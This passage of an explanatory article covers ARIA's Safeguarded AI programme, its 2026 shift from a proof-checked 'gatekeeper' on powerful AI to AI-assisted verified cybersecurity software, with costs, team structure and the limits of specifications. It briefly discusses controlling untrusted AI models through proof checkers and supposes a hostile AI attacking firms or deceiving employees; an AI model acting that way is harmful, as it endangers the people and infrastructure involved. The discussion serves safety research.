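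Existing projects on applications continued. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

### The new thesis of May 2026

Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change of course. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for producing proofs, and changed its goal from reaching an international agreement to making society more resilient.

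Most existing proof software is designed for a person writing the proof. Ammann wants tools that let many AI agents work on the same large proof at once. One proposal is a shared database that can require a valid proof before it accepts a new entry, so that every theorem in it is true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound. The database would also keep failed attempts for other agents to learn from. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, and software would show them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

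The new thesis takes up another objection to the original plan, that the recipient of a correct proof still needs to know that it describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would let rivals cooperate with very little trust, much as inspections support nuclear treaties. Ammann treats the link between a proof and the real system as a problem that still needs research.

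### HACMS and the turn to cybersecurity

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application, which is a good choice given the earlier objections, because a program's surroundings consist mostly of the messages it receives. A proof can cover every possible message without predicting who will send which one. Such a guarantee comes close to the highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the hardware.

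The agency's main precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive. HACMS put verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and had experts try to hack them. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. The experts were testing whether attackers could take over the software, which is a much narrower question than whether the helicopter would fly safely.

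The amount of work verification requires has discouraged others from following this example. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA hopes that language models will greatly reduce this work, and cites their success rates in writing verified programs.

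AI has also made attacks easier. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, considered 14 of them severe. Dalrymple had suggested in late 2025 that ARIA start with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send signals that once had their own wires.

ARIA set aside £20 million for the call. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software, and to fund one independent "red team" to attack that software. The teams would work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams would build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team would attack it for one week, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

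ARIA argues that attackers exploit behaviour that a program's designers did not intend. If a proof confines the program to its intended behaviour, then "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". This holds only for attacks that the specification covers. For example, a verified firewall that admits anyone with a valid password will also admit someone who has stolen one. ARIA excludes attacks that deceive people or exploit badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from hardware. It cites an estimate that attacks on the software itself account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

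The programme includes a red team because a specification may be incomplete. If the red team breaks into a verified component, either the specification was incomplete or one of the proof's assumptions was false. The programme still relies on testing to find mistakes that a proof checker cannot detect.

ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. Its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says ARIA will announce the successful teams "in the coming months" and gives no results from the cycles. The call remains open to further blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for one round of proposals. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that, of the 22 theory projects, at least eleven were active and at least seven had closed by September.

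### Proofs about software instead of limits on AI

ARIA kept the programme's mathematical core. It left the existing contracts for the tools and theory unchanged, and it still wants a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. In both the original and revised versions, untrusted AI models search for proofs and a small program checks them. Ammann hopes to return to power grids, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

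The programme has moved away from making a gatekeeper a condition for using powerful AI. Proofs would originally have limited what a powerful AI could do, but in the cybersecurity projects they limit what a particular piece of software can do, whoever wrote it or attacks it. A verified firewall may protect a water company from a hostile AI, but it does not stop that AI from attacking a company without one or from deceiving an employee.

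This more modest aim is much easier to adopt, because a company that installs a verified firewall benefits even if no other company installs one. The gatekeeper plan needed the leading developers and their governments to accept the same restrictions, since anyone who refused could gain an advantage.

ARIA gave up its main demonstrations on physical systems before they could show whether anyone can build a good enough world model. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for an agreement. The objections about biology and human behaviour remain as strong as they were in 2024.

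The new plan also depends more on other ways of making AI safe. Dalrymple had proposed the gatekeeper because he thought tests and similar methods could not ensure safety, even in combination. Ammann's agents do not need blind trust either, but she writes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also leaves open whether ARIA should assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
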